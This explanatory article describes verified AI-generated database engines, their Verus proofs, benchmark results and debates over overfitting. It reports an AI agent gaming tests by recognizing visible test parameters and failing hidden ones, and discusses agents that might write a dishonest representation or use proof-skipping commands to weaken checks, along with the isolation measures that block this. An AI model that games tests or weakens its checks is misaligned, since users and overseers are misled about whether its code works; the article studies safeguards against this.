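SQLSpec defines a set of permitted outcomes for each query, because SQL sometimes leaves a choice. If a query asks for the two suppliers with the highest balances and two suppliers tie for second place, either may appear in the answer. The set for the counting query has only one member, normally a one-row table containing the count. If the count were above 2⁶³ − 1, the largest signed 64-bit integer, the only permitted outcome would be SQL error 22003 (number out of range). Some of the audited engines let a total wrap around to a negative number, so they could not meet such a requirement.

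SQLSpec also follows SQL's rules for NULL, the marker for a missing value. A comparison with NULL is "unknown" rather than true or false, and a filter keeps a row only if its condition is true. A query for readings above 4 therefore leaves out a missing reading, and so does a query for readings not above 4. An engine that treated "unknown" as "false" would wrongly include the missing reading in the second query's results.

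### Storage and query correctness

Much of a synthesized engine's speed comes from its storage layout, so GenDB-V lets the agent design the layout. Because SQLSpec defines the query's meaning on the original tables, the requirement has to connect that meaning to code that reads a layout nobody specified in advance.

The agent writes a builder, B, which converts a database D into a stored form S. It also writes a precise description, Rep(S, D), of what it means for S to represent D. For a plain array, Rep(S, D) could require the array to have the same length and the same values as the column. Valid(D) means that D obeys the declared types and constraints. The agent must then prove three formulas, starting with builder correctness:

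for all D: Valid(D) ⇒ Rep(B(D), D).

In words, whenever a database is valid, the stored form that the builder makes from it represents that database.

Rep is the one definition in these formulas that comes from the agent, so a careless or dishonest Rep could make builder correctness too easy to prove. GenDB-V guards against this by also requiring losslessness:

for all S, D₁, D₂: Rep(S, D₁) and Rep(S, D₂) ⇒ D₁ = D₂.

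Losslessness means that two different databases cannot have the same stored form. If the builder sorted the readings and discarded their original order, 5, 5, 9, 0 and 0, 5, 5, 9 would have the same stored form. The count would still be right, but the proof would fail. The builder may sort the readings only if it keeps enough information to restore the original order. For the same reason, the agent cannot drop a column that the query never reads.

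The last formula is query correctness. Q(p) is the SQLSpec tree with the parameter values p filled in, and E(S, p) is the result that the generated program returns:

for all D, S and permitted p: Valid(D) and Rep(S, D) ⇒ Allowed(D, Q(p), E(S, p)).

For every valid database, every stored form that represents it and every permitted parameter value, the program returns an outcome that SQLSpec permits for the original database. The one exception is that the program may report that it has run out of capacity if an intermediate value is too large for the hardware's number types, but it must not return a wrong number.

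The formulas share the same Rep, which prevents the builder and the query code from interpreting the stored data differently. For example, a builder could add one to each reading and store 6, 6, 10 and 1. This loses no information, but query code that compared the stored numbers directly with k would be wrong. A test with k = 4 would still pass because the code would return the correct answer, 3. With k = 5, it would return 3 instead of 1. The proof would fail because it covers every k. A mistake of this kind happened in the original GenDB, where agents sometimes ignored the scale of stored decimals.

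### Proving a loop that counts

The agent writes its code and proofs in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) describe how a programmer states what must be true before a function runs (`requires`) and what the function guarantees afterwards (`ensures`). Verus turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas and sends them to Z3, a program that tries to prove them automatically. Specifications can use integers of any size, but executable code must use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the proof must also show that the code's numbers don't overflow.

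Loops need extra help because the number of repetitions depends on the data. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For the counting query, the agent first defines a prefix count,

C(v, k, i) = the number of positions j with 0 ≤ j < i and v[j] > k.

This is the number of readings above k among the first i readings in the array v. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

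```
while row < v.len()
    invariant 0 <= matched <= row <= v.len(),
              matched == C(v, k, row)
    decreases v.len() - row
{
    if v[row] > k { matched = matched + 1; }
    row = row + 1;
}
```

With the example data and k = 4, the variables change as follows:

| Readings processed (`row`) | Latest reading | `matched` | C(v, 4, `row`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
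| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The table checks one list, but the proof has to cover all of them. At the start, `matched` and the prefix count are both 0. For each pass, the agent proves a small lemma,

C(v, k, row + 1) = C(v, k, row) + [v[row] > k],

where the bracket is 1 if the reading is above k and 0 otherwise. The loop body adds the same amount to `matched`, so if the two were equal before the pass, they are equal after it. When the loop ends, `row` equals the length of the array, and `matched` is the count for the whole array. The bounds in the invariant keep the code from reading past the end of the array or overflowing the counter. The `decreases` line names a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which proves that the loop stops.

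If the agent had written `>=` instead of `>`, the program would still return 3 for this data and k = 4, because no reading equals 4. Verus would reject it anyway, because for a reading equal to k, the code would add 1 and the lemma would add 0.

The loop proof is the middle of three layers. Below it, a contract for the storage reader guarantees that the array v has one element for each row of the table, with the same values. Above it, a bridge lemma connects the loop's result to SQLSpec. It uses induction on the number of rows to prove that the prefix count for the whole array equals the number of rows that the SQLSpec filter keeps. Together, the layers give

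matched = C(v, k, length of v) = number of rows in F_k(D),

which is 3 in the example. Lao and Trummer split the proof this way because a single proof of an optimized program would be too large for the agents to develop and for Verus to check. If the agent later changes the storage but the reader still meets the same contract, the proof of the loop doesn't have to change.

Z3 proves many of the smaller steps without help, but it does not find proofs by induction on its own. In an example from Lattuada and colleagues, a function computes Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, each the sum of the previous two) with 64-bit integers. The proof that no addition overflows relies on the sequence never decreasing, which the programmer has to prove by induction. GenDB-V's agents write the equivalent lemmas for queries. Using agents for this became practical only recently. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collects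 Verus proof tasks from systems software, including 460 whose original proofs used helper lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 87 percent of those 460. The smaller model o4-mini, with an earlier agent system, completed only 20 percent of the whole benchmark.

### Skipping blocks safely

Reading every value is slow if few of them match. A common optimization, called a zone map, divides a column into blocks and stores the largest value in each. If the example column is split into the blocks (5, 5) and (9, 0), the stored maximums are 5 and 9. For k = 6, the program can skip the first block, because a block whose maximum is at most 6 can't contain a reading above 6. It reads only the second block and returns 1.

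This shortcut gives wrong answers if a stored maximum is too low. GenDB-V therefore makes the agent include in Rep the property that x(r) ≤ m_b for every block b with stored maximum m_b and every row r in b. The builder must come with a proof that it always creates storage with this property. The query proof can then use the property to show that if m_b ≤ k, then x(r) ≤ m_b ≤ k for every row r in the block, so none of the block's readings counts.

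A faulty builder might save time by storing the first reading in each block as the maximum. This gives the right maximums for the blocks (5, 5) and (9, 0), so a test on this data would pass. But another valid table could have a block (0, 9), for which the builder would store 0, so the builder proof would fail.

The program can take another shortcut because the table definition declares that readings cannot be negative. For any k below zero, it can return the number of rows without reading any values. The proof still holds because Valid(D) includes the declared constraint. By contrast, TPC-H's table definitions do not limit an order to 64 lines, so code that relied on such a limit could not be proved correct unless it also handled longer orders.

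An agent can still use a pattern it has noticed in the data if the code checks for it. GenDB-V's program for TPC-H's query 21, which looks for suppliers that delayed an order, assumes that the lines of each order are stored next to each other. It checks this as it runs and switches to a slower general algorithm if they aren't. The proof covers both paths, so a wrong guess about the data makes the query slower, possibly much slower, but doesn't change the answer.

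### An isolated check

Proofs take far more work than tests, so GenDB-V's agents first compile trial versions, compare the results with a reference system and measure the speed. Once an agent has found its fastest design, it freezes the algorithm and writes the proof. Lao and Trummer chose this order because agents that start with proofs may waste effort on slow designs or settle for simple ones that are easy to prove correct.

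The agent then submits its work to a separate environment, where the SQLSpec files, table definitions, permitted parameter ranges and accepted Rep are read-only. A fixed entry function checks the inputs, calls the agent's code and has the correctness formula as its `ensures` condition. The agent therefore can't weaken the requirement, add an assumption about the input or prove the correctness of a function that the query doesn't use.

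Verus has two commands, `assume` and `admit`, that make it accept a statement without proof. They are useful while someone is developing a proof, but an agent could use them to skip the hard parts of a proof. If it assumed something false, it could prove anything. GenDB-V disables both commands and rejects external libraries and Rust's "unsafe" features, which bypass some of the language's memory checks. Verus checks the whole program and compiles it in the same run, so the verified code is the code that runs. The compiler removes the specifications and proofs, so they don't slow down queries.

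### The trusted foundation

The guarantee depends on SQLSpec and the translation from SQL being correct, but not on trusting the agent. If the translator turned "greater than" into "at least", Verus would accept only code that made the same mistake. Lao and Trummer also trust Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler and runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Lattuada and colleagues designed Verus to rely on Rust's own check of how programs share memory, so that check must be correct too. The proof that queries finish assumes that the machine has enough memory and that the operating system keeps giving the program time to run.

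Some independent evidence supports SQLSpec. GenDB-V's programs returned the same answers as DuckDB, whose developers had no part in writing SQLSpec, on every database that had exposed wrong answers in Bespoke OLAP's code.

The supported subset of SQL includes filters, joins, subqueries, grouping, sorting and row limits, and covers all 28 templates in the experiments. The entry function rejects queries outside this subset. The formulas cover loading a database and querying it, but not later changes to the data, simultaneous transactions or crash recovery. For parallel queries, GenDB-V supports only designs in which threads read shared data and each writes to its own memory. Designs in which several threads update the same structure, such as the shared table that the original GenDB used for TPC-H's third query, are future work.

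### Speed of the verified programs

Lao and Trummer had Claude Opus 5.5 generate verified programs for all 22 TPC-H templates at scale factor 100 and for the six SEC-EDGAR templates. The test server had two 16-core Intel Xeon processors (64 threads in total) and 384 gigabytes of memory. The target for each template was five times the speed of DuckDB or Umbra, whichever was faster, and the agent had at most five submissions to reach it.

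Storage rules kept the agents from saving query answers alongside the data, which the losslessness requirement alone would have allowed. The stored data could not take up more space than the source files, which were 114.64 gigabytes for TPC-H and 5.44 gigabytes for SEC-EDGAR. Agents could sort and compress tables, add block maximums and build indexes on single tables. They could not keep extra copies of the data, links between rows of different tables, joined tables, totals or other calculated values. A program checked the sizes. Lao and Trummer audited the generated code for violations of the other rules and found none.

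They ran a separate experiment with plain arrays, in which the agents could optimize only the query code. The table gives the total time in seconds for each set of queries.

| Workload | Threads | DuckDB | Umbra | GenDB-V, plain arrays | GenDB-V, custom storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 1 | 367.8 | 170.1 | 50.1 | 10.4 |
| TPC-H | 32 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| TPC-H | 64 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
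| SEC-EDGAR | 1 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| SEC-EDGAR | 32 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.078 |
| SEC-EDGAR | 64 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.076 |

With custom storage, GenDB-V was faster than DuckDB and Umbra on every template at all three thread counts. With plain arrays, it was faster than DuckDB in 83 of 84 comparisons and faster than Umbra in 70 of 84. Custom storage was about five times as fast as plain arrays on the TPC-H total and 10 to 24 times as fast on the SEC-EDGAR total.

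The paper's headline speedups are geometric means, each the nth root of the product of the speedups on n queries. For speedups of 4 and 100, for example, the geometric mean is 20. On TPC-H, the geometric means are 51.6x over DuckDB and 22.0x over Umbra. The ratios of total times are smaller, 22x and 16x at 64 threads, because a geometric mean gives a large gain on a short query as much weight as the same gain on a long one.

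Query 2 shows how large such a gain can be. It finds the suppliers that offer a certain kind of part at the lowest price in a region and returns the 100 with the highest account balances. GenDB-V's custom storage lists supplier positions in order of balance. The program checks each supplier in this order against the query's conditions, and stops once it has at least 100 matches and the balance drops below that of the last match. The proof shows that no supplier further down the list could belong in the answer, even with ties. The query took 0.73 milliseconds on one thread, compared with 165 milliseconds for the program that used plain arrays.

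The comparison used the databases' default storage, whereas the agents designed theirs around known queries. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a blog post by Umbra co-creator Thomas Neumann, attributes much of the speed to tuning for this benchmark. He criticizes the speedups but confirms that the code checks its assumptions about the data.

### Verified code against Bespoke OLAP's

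The comparison with Bespoke OLAP is closer, since both systems generate code for known templates. Lao and Trummer ran its maintained version with the same model and settings. These are the geometric mean times per query, in milliseconds:

| Workload | Threads | Bespoke OLAP | GenDB-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 1 | 176.3 | 137.2 |
| TPC-H | 32 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| TPC-H | 64 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| SEC-EDGAR | 1 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
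| SEC-EDGAR | 32 | 22.6 | 6.6 |
| SEC-EDGAR | 64 | 34.9 | 6.4 |

On one thread, Bespoke OLAP took 28 percent longer than GenDB-V on TPC-H and 16 percent longer on SEC-EDGAR. The gap was much wider with many threads, partly because of how the systems use them. Bespoke OLAP's prompt requires the agent to use the configured number of threads, even if managing them takes more time than they save. GenDB-V treats that number as a maximum, and its program for query 2 uses one thread even when 64 are available. With each system at its best thread count, GenDB-V was about twice as fast on TPC-H and 3.5 times as fast on SEC-EDGAR. It was still faster on parameter values that neither system had been given during generation.

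These results show that requiring a proof doesn't have to make the code slow, but not that it makes code faster, because the two systems also differ in their prompts, tools and storage rules.

The proofs add to the cost. With custom storage, the 22 TPC-H programs cost $1,868 in model fees, or about $85 each, and took a median of 5.4 hours, while the six SEC-EDGAR programs cost $442 and took a median of 3.5 hours. With plain arrays, the TPC-H programs cost $1,285 and the SEC-EDGAR programs cost $390. The custom-storage TPC-H programs cost nearly seven times as much as the Darmstadt group's TPC-H engine, though that group used a different model.

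The median TPC-H program has about 6,500 lines. Specifications, contracts and proofs make up 77 percent of the code across the two workloads, which would leave roughly 1,500 executable lines in a program of that length. A reviewer can focus on SQLSpec and the translator, because Verus checks the agent's proofs.

### One engine for every supported query

A template program cannot answer a query that nobody planned for. GenDB-V's general engine accepts any supported query on the TPC-H tables, and one proof covers this infinite set of queries.

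The proof works because every query is a tree built from a limited set of SQLSpec blocks. The leaves read tables, and a storage contract guarantees that they return the right rows. Every other block takes its input from the blocks below it, and its proof shows that its output is correct if those inputs are. A filter, for instance, needs only one proof, whether its input is a table or the result of five joins. Applying these proofs from the leaves up proves the whole query correct, whatever its size.

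The starting point was a simple interpreter with a complete proof of this kind. It ran one block at a time and stored every intermediate table, which made it slow. On scale factor 1, a hundredth of the data in the main experiment, it finished only two of the 22 TPC-H queries within a minute.

The agent then improved the engine in rounds. In each round, it measured the current version, picked a bottleneck, and wrote replacement code and a new proof. The new version replaced the old one only if it passed verification and ran the workload faster. Version 2 finished all 22 queries at scale factor 100 and beat DuckDB on one thread. Version 16 took 109.3 seconds on one thread, which Lao and Trummer report as 3.4 times as fast as DuckDB and 1.52 times as fast as Umbra. On 64 threads it took 9.16 seconds, which they report as 1.8 times as fast as DuckDB and 1.27 times as fast as Umbra. However, Umbra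 ran faster with 32 threads than with 64, and its best total in the template experiment was 10.2 seconds, only 11 percent longer than the engine's 9.16.

Some of the engine's speed comes from query-rewriting rules that the agent proved correct during development. When GPT-5 edited query plans in the experiments by Erol and colleagues, each edit had to be tested because it might change the query's answer. GenDB-V's engine can apply its proven rules to new queries without such tests. It also chooses the join order as it runs, based on the number of rows left after filtering and on small samples.

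Query 13 counts each customer's orders. The usual method pairs every customer with every matching order and then counts the pairs, but the engine looks up the customer's range in an index and counts the entries there. This rewrite is subtle because SQL gives a customer without orders one row with an empty order number. `COUNT(*)` counts that row and returns 1, while `COUNT(o_orderkey)` ignores it and returns 0. The proof has to handle both kinds of count, which a programmer could easily confuse.

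The engine cost $1,229 to develop and has about 104,000 lines, of which 68 percent are specifications and proofs. Its guarantee covers every supported query, but its speed was measured only on the 22 queries used to guide its development. Other queries may run on slower parts of the engine or, in the worst case, on the original interpreter.

### JetStream's proofs for changing data

GenDB-V's formulas describe a database that has already been loaded, but most databases keep changing. *JetStream* (Balasingam, Ngom and colleagues at MIT, 2026) generates programs, called accelerators, that speed up known queries inside an existing database, such as DuckDB or PostgreSQL. The host database still stores the data, handles transactions, recovers from crashes and answers all other queries.

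The fastest accelerators keep partial results in memory and update them after each change. For example, an accelerator might hold a count of the readings above 4. If there are three such readings and a transaction changes one of them from 9 to 3, the host sends −1 for the 9 and +1 for the 3, and the accelerator lowers its count to 2. GenDB-V's storage rules prohibit such precomputed totals, so the two systems' speedups are not comparable.

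JetStream can check an accelerator by differential testing or require a Verus proof. For a proof, a translator called QSem derives the requirement that the code must meet from the SQL text, and the agent can't change that requirement. QSem also generates checks on the requirement. One shows that only one full answer meets the requirement before any row limit is applied, which would expose a faulty requirement that accepted any subset of the correct groups.

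The agent must prove three operations correct: building the stored results from the tables, updating them after a transaction, and answering a query from them. During verification, each set of stored results comes with an imaginary copy of the database it represents. The update proof must show that if the old results matched the old database, the new results match the new one. Verus removes the imaginary copy before the program runs.

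Queries may also arrive while an update is in progress. JetStream therefore stores each update as a new version without changing old ones, and each query reads the version that matches its view of the database. Balasingam and colleagues proved this part once, and the proof covers every accelerator. An accelerator may decline to answer a query, and the host database then runs it instead. An accelerator that always declined would never give a wrong answer, so the requirement limits when it may decline.

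The proof assumes that the host reports every change correctly and in the right order. An agent writes the code that connects the host to the accelerator, and JetStream tests this code but doesn't prove it correct. If this code missed a change, a proven accelerator could return an out-of-date total. GenDB-V has no agent-written code in its trusted foundation, but it doesn't track changes.

The two systems also support different parts of SQL. GenDB-V follows SQL's full logic for missing values and its rules for errors such as overflow. Lao and Trummer describe JetStream as requiring columns without missing values, but the JetStream paper reports partial support. QSem accepts missing values where ordinary true-or-false logic gives the same result as SQL's full logic, and otherwise rejects the query before an agent writes any code.

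On TPC-H at scale factor 20, the tested accelerators were 584 times as fast as DuckDB by geometric mean, and the verified ones were 89 times as fast. The verified accelerators used one thread, while DuckDB used 40. Accelerators without stored results, which JetStream checked only by testing, were 1.96 times as fast as DuckDB, so nearly all of the gain comes from work done before the query arrives. When about 10,000 rows changed per second, the speedups fell to 139 for tested accelerators and 46 for verified ones, including the time spent on updates. One verified accelerator, for query 15, was slower than DuckDB even when the data did not change.

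Query 6 shows why the verified accelerators are slower. It adds up revenue from a year of shipments whose discount is within a given range and whose quantity is below a limit. The tested accelerator keeps a grid of running totals for each month, so it can get a month's answer from two stored numbers. But one changed row can affect many totals in the grid, and a proof has to account for all of them. The agent that had to write a proof chose sorted lists with a separate total for each combination of discount, date and quantity. A changed row then affects only one total, but each query has to search the lists and add up the matching totals. The tested version was 126 times as fast as DuckDB, and the verified version was 32 times as fast.

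The tested grid also relies on discounts being between 0 and 10 percent and quantities being whole numbers up to 50, as in TPC-H's generated data. It gives no answer for any month with a row outside those limits. This safeguard is the same kind as GenDB-V's check on query 21, but only tests support the grid's version.

The verified accelerators also used more memory, taking up 45.6 gigabytes together with the database, compared with 28.4 for the tested ones, because the agents chose data structures that were easy to reason about over compact ones. Generating all 22 verified accelerators cost $335, about $15 each, while the tested ones cost $42 in total. JetStream used cheaper models than GenDB-V for most of the writing, but most of the money went to advice from a stronger model when a proof stalled.

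Balasingam and colleagues also gave a single Claude Code agent the same task for seven of the queries. When its code only had to pass tests, the agent wrote code that recognized the parameter values in the visible tests and failed on the hidden ones. When it had to supply a proof, its accelerators passed and were 67 times as fast as DuckDB, slightly faster than those from JetStream's full set of agents.

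## Whether benchmark speedups carry over to other data and queries

GenDB-V's proofs cover every database the table definitions allow, but Lao and Trummer measured its speed on only two datasets, with templates the agents already had. A program can give correct answers on all data and still be fast only on the benchmark. The database industry had this problem in the 1990s, when people did the tuning.

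### Why the TPC retired TPC-D

The TPC introduced TPC-D in 1995 to represent a company whose analysts ask unplanned questions about a large store of business data. But the benchmark's 17 read-only queries were public, so vendors could prepare for them. They released databases that computed many of the required totals while loading the data. Shanley (1999) reported in *TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999* that several queries took almost no time by early 1999.

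Suppose a query adds up revenue by country over 100 million orders. If the database has already stored the totals for 25 countries, the query reads 25 numbers instead of 100 million rows. Those totals don't speed up a query for revenue by product. Oracle's million-dollar challenge to Microsoft relied on this effect. Otey (1999) points out in *All's Fair?* that Oracle chose a query that suited its product, the fifth query in the TPC-D benchmark.

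The TPC's members agreed that stored totals helped customers who run the same reports repeatedly, but objected that TPC-D no longer measured unplanned queries. They therefore created TPC-R for known reports, with precomputed answers allowed, and TPC-H for unplanned queries. According to *TPC Benchmark Status May, 1999* (Shanley, 1999), neither benchmark generally let vendors divide tables using knowledge of the stored values.

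GenDB-V's template programs do the job described in TPC-R, but they run TPC-H's queries, and Lao and Trummer compared them with databases in their default configurations.

### Neumann's speed limit

Thomas Neumann, who co-created Umbra and so has a stake in the comparison, argued in an October 2026 post, "The Benchmarking Crisis", that AI agents had begun to overfit database benchmarks. In November, on the blog Database Architects, he applied the argument to GenDB-V, starting with the speed of computer memory.

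At scale factor 10, TPC-H's 22 queries read about 15 gigabytes of compressed data. The memory in Neumann's desktop machine delivers 54 gigabytes per second, so reading the data takes at least

15 GB ÷ 54 GB/s ≈ 0.28 seconds.

Umbra runs all the queries in about 0.54 seconds. An engine that reads the same data on the same machine needs at least 0.28 seconds, so it can be at most about 1.9 times as fast as Umbra, far less than the 22-fold speedup that Lao and Trummer report.

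The limit of 1.9 doesn't apply directly to their experiment, which used a server with two Xeon processors and ten times as much data. If the queries there read 150 gigabytes, Umbra processed only about 15 gigabytes per second in its best total time of 10.2 seconds. Even if the server's memory were no faster than Neumann's, reading the data would take 2.8 seconds, which would allow a 3.7-fold speedup. On one thread, Umbra took 170 seconds, or less than a gigabyte per second, so the processor was the bottleneck and leaner code could make it much faster.

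GenDB-V's programs with custom storage took 0.75 seconds on 64 threads. Reading all 150 gigabytes of data in that time would require 200 gigabytes per second, so it is much more likely that the programs read only part of it. Any index legitimately saves time this way, but the speedup then depends on having the right index for the query.

### A supplier list for one query

Neumann attributes GenDB-V's largest gains to data structures that the agents designed for individual queries and that the programs build when they load the data. One is a list of suppliers sorted by account balance, which lets query 2 finish in under a millisecond. On one thread at scale factor 100, query 17 takes about 15 milliseconds and query 4 about 17. Neumann compares these near-constant times to what happened to TPC-D.

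Lao and Trummer's storage rules prohibited stored totals and joined tables. A list of suppliers sorted by balance contains no query answers, and a database administrator could create a similar index by hand. But the list helps only queries that need suppliers in that order, so it doesn't help a user who wants the suppliers with the most late deliveries.

Lao and Trummer didn't compare GenDB-V with versions of DuckDB and Umbra whose storage an expert had tuned for the same 22 queries. That comparison would show how much of the speedup comes from the generated code. Their plain-array experiment helps because it removes the custom storage, and GenDB-V's average speedups there fall to between 1.84 and 5.49. Neumann found these figures plausible at first but changed his mind after reading the code.

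### Guessing the row from the key

TPC-H's query 18 finds customers who have placed very large orders, so it has to match each order with its customer and its order lines. A database normally does this with an index or a hash table. GenDB-V's program instead uses the numbering scheme of dbgen, the tool that generates TPC-H's data, to calculate where the matching row should be.

Dbgen numbers customers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so customer k is in row k − 1, counting from 0. For orders, it uses only eight of every 32 numbers. The i-th order gets the key

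k = 32 × ⌊i/8⌋ + (i mod 8),

where ⌊i/8⌋ is i/8 rounded down and i mod 8 is the remainder. The program reverses the formula:

row = 8 × ⌊k/32⌋ + (k mod 32) − 1.

The thirteenth order, for example, has the key 32 × 1 + 5 = 37. To find key 37, the program calculates row 8 × 1 + 5 − 1 = 12, which is the thirteenth row when counting from 0, and goes directly to that row without using an index.

The program then checks that the row contains order 37. If it doesn't, the program searches the table row by row. The proof covers both cases, so the answer is right for any valid data, but the proof doesn't limit how long the search takes.

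If someone deletes the first order and reloads the data, every later order moves up one row and the guess for each one is wrong. Row 12, for example, now contains order 38 instead of order 37. At scale factor 100, the table has 150 million orders, and a search from the beginning reads about 75 million of them on average. Neumann expects that a single deletion or insertion in the middle could make the program extremely slow, but he gives no measurements.

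Learned indexes, described earlier, also predict a row's position from its key, but they are less fragile because they search near the predicted position. The same search would work here, because after one deletion the right row is next to the predicted position. The sudden slowdown comes from the agent's choice of fallback, and the agent had no reason to choose a better one for dbgen's data.

### The evidence from SEC-EDGAR

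SEC-EDGAR consists of real company filings, so GenDB-V's results on it give some idea of how much TPC-H's data generator, dbgen, matters. With plain arrays and each system at its best thread count, GenDB-V was 2.6 times as fast as Umbra on the TPC-H total but only 2 percent faster on SEC-EDGAR. Fitting the code to dbgen may explain part of this difference, but the benchmarks also differ in queries and data size. With custom storage, GenDB-V was nearly ten times as fast as Umbra on SEC-EDGAR, so designing storage around known queries evidently works on real data too.

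Lao and Trummer also tried parameter values that the agents had not seen. On TPC-H, GenDB-V's average time rose from 137 to 153 milliseconds on one thread and fell from 17.0 to 16.3 milliseconds on 64 threads. The speed therefore carries over to new dates and countries in the same query templates. But these tests used the same data and didn't cover new kinds of queries.

### What Lao defended and conceded

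Jiale Lao accepted the observations in Neumann's post in a comment under it. Lao's main defence is that GenDB-V is meant to use knowledge of the workload, because it builds an engine for one customer's tables, data, frequent queries and hardware. Lao says unplanned queries should go to an engine like Umbra or DuckDB. *Demonstrating GenDB* had proposed this split for the original GenDB before Neumann's criticism.

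Lao also suggested that when a check fails, the program could pass the query to Umbra or DuckDB instead of using its own slow code. That would remove most of the slowdown, but the fallback's answers would no longer be guaranteed correct, because nobody has proved those engines correct.

Lao agreed with Neumann about the row formula. Lao thinks a program may rely on a property that its own storage creates, or on one that the customer declares and the system checks, but not on an accident of the data generator. Lao's example of a good idea is query 21 with custom storage. The program keeps the lines of each order together, whatever sequence they arrive in, so it can check each order separately instead of matching the whole table of order lines against itself.

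This rule is sensible, but the same code can satisfy or violate it depending on the data. Many companies number their customers 1, 2, 3 and store them in that order. For such a company, the customer formula would use a true property of its data, but would still fail after the first deletion. So it also matters how much slower the program becomes when the property stops holding.

Neumann was not satisfied, because the paper's title is an instruction to stop handcrafting engines. He thinks GenDB-V could be a useful addition to a database, like earlier tools that recommend indexes, but not a replacement for one. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, quotes later comments in which Lao conceded this point too. Lao promised to change the title and proposed the narrower claim that a synthesized engine can outperform an untuned general-purpose engine on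 a specific target.

### GPU programs on ten times the data

GenDB-V's programs have to check their assumptions. *From Custom-Fit to Portable* (Kabadzhov, Marinelli and Appuswamy, 2026) shows what can happen without such checks. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs to run the 13 queries of the Star Schema Benchmark on GPUs. These queries join a large table of sales to small tables of customers, suppliers, parts and dates.

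The SHADB system prompts the model for a plan and a matching program. It rejects programs that do part of the work outside the GPU, compares each result with DuckDB's, and measures how the program uses the hardware. It then prompts the model again with these measurements. The full process took 4.2 hours and cost $126.

At scale factor 100, with 600 million sales, the generated programs ran all 13 queries in 78 milliseconds. HeavyDB, an established GPU database, took 580 milliseconds. Crystal, a set of GPU programs that experts wrote by hand for this benchmark, took 199. Part of the advantage over Crystal came from reading less data. Crystal loads every column that a query mentions, whereas the generated programs stop reading a row once it fails a condition. For one query, this cut the data read from 9.6 to 3.0 gigabytes.

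Kabadzhov and colleagues then took programs that the model had written for scale factor 10 and ran them unchanged at scale factor 100. Two of the 13 gave correct answers, five crashed, and six returned wrong answers without reporting an error. The programs contained the smaller dataset's table sizes and key ranges as fixed numbers. For example, an array with one entry per customer is too short when there are ten times as many customers, so the program reads or writes memory past the end of the array.

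SHADB does not guarantee that its programs will work at another scale, so this test went beyond their intended use. But a growing business's tables change size all the time. A program could at least check the sizes when it starts and exit if they have changed.

### Moving the good ideas into a general engine

Kabadzhov and colleagues also asked which of the generated programs' techniques would work in a general engine. They added several to SYCLDB, a database engine that runs on GPUs from different manufacturers, and measured the total time for the 13 queries after each addition.

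| Version of SYCLDB | Total time |
|---|---|
| Original | 604 ms |
| Runs each query's main steps in a single pass over the sales | 230 ms |
| Also keeps intermediate values in the processor's registers | 169 ms |
| Also finds a matching row and its value with one read | 105 ms |
| Also reads several rows at a time in simple scans | 99 ms |

The generated programs, at 78 milliseconds, were only 1.27 times as fast as the final version. The one-read lookup needs keys without large gaps, which this benchmark has, so SYCLDB checks the range of the keys and uses its ordinary method if the range is unsuitable. The generated programs lacked this kind of check.

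The improved SYCLDB also took only 1.9 times as long to process twice as much data. With one setting changed, it ran on an AMD GPU in 182 milliseconds, compared with 151 for programs that SHADB generated specifically for that GPU. Kabadzhov and colleagues conclude that for GPUs it makes more sense to improve a general engine and use language models to discover techniques for it. They don't extend this conclusion to ordinary processors, where general engines have more overhead to remove.

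Their result is good evidence that much of a synthesized program's speed can come from techniques that aren't tied to one query. It is weaker evidence about SYCLDB's speed on other workloads, because they chose the improvements by studying programs for these 13 queries and then tested them on the same 13. The general engine may have been overfitted to the benchmark too.

### Queries that the builder has never seen

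Instructions alone may not prevent overfitting. *The benchmarkpocalypse*, a 2026 blog post, describes an agent that spent a month building a program for searching text by pattern, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark but no real supervision. The finished program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading library on a broad set of tests. The post presents this speedup as an example of a claim readers should distrust, because agents tend to overfit unless someone sets up strict safeguards.

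Keeping the test queries secret is a more reliable safeguard. In *Surprise Benchmarking*, Benson, Binnig and colleagues (2024) propose that developers submit a finished database to an independent organizer, who runs it on hidden queries. Developers get the full test setup and a sample workload beforehand, so that incompatible formats don't cause failures. After each round, the organizer publishes the queries and prepares new ones.

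The hidden queries would include ordinary queries that the known benchmark leaves out, common mistakes such as using text instead of numbers as keys, and extreme cases such as enormously long queries. In a trial with the databases PostgreSQL and MonetDB, two of five new queries took surprisingly long on PostgreSQL. Long text keys also slowed PostgreSQL considerably but had little effect on MonetDB. The TPC-H queries had not revealed either weakness.

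A language model wrote the five queries, and about a third of its output didn't run. After about 30 queries, it began to repeat itself. An organizer who relies on one model and one prompt may therefore produce surprise queries that another model can anticipate.

*SQLStorm* is a benchmark meant to be too large to tune for. Schmidt, Leis, Neumann and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model to write queries about real data from the programming site Stack Overflow. They generated 35,000 queries from seven prompts for about $16, and more than 18,000 remained after filtering. Umbra used about 12,800 different query plans for these, but only 30 for 44,000 queries made from TPC-H's 22 templates.

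GenDB-V costs about $85 per template, so writing a verified program for every SQLStorm query would cost more than $1.5 million. GenDB-V would also have to reject some queries, because it doesn't support recursive queries or window functions, which calculate things like running totals. But SQLStorm's queries are public, and a general engine can still be tuned to their common features and to the Stack Overflow data. A broad test suite didn't rule out overfitting in the text-search program either.

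According to Foma's post, Neumann gives two conditions for a benchmark that agents can't easily defeat: the builder must not know the workload in advance, and the data must change over time. The row formula would still work for new queries on the same data, because dbgen's numbering would be intact, but deleting some orders would immediately expose the formula.

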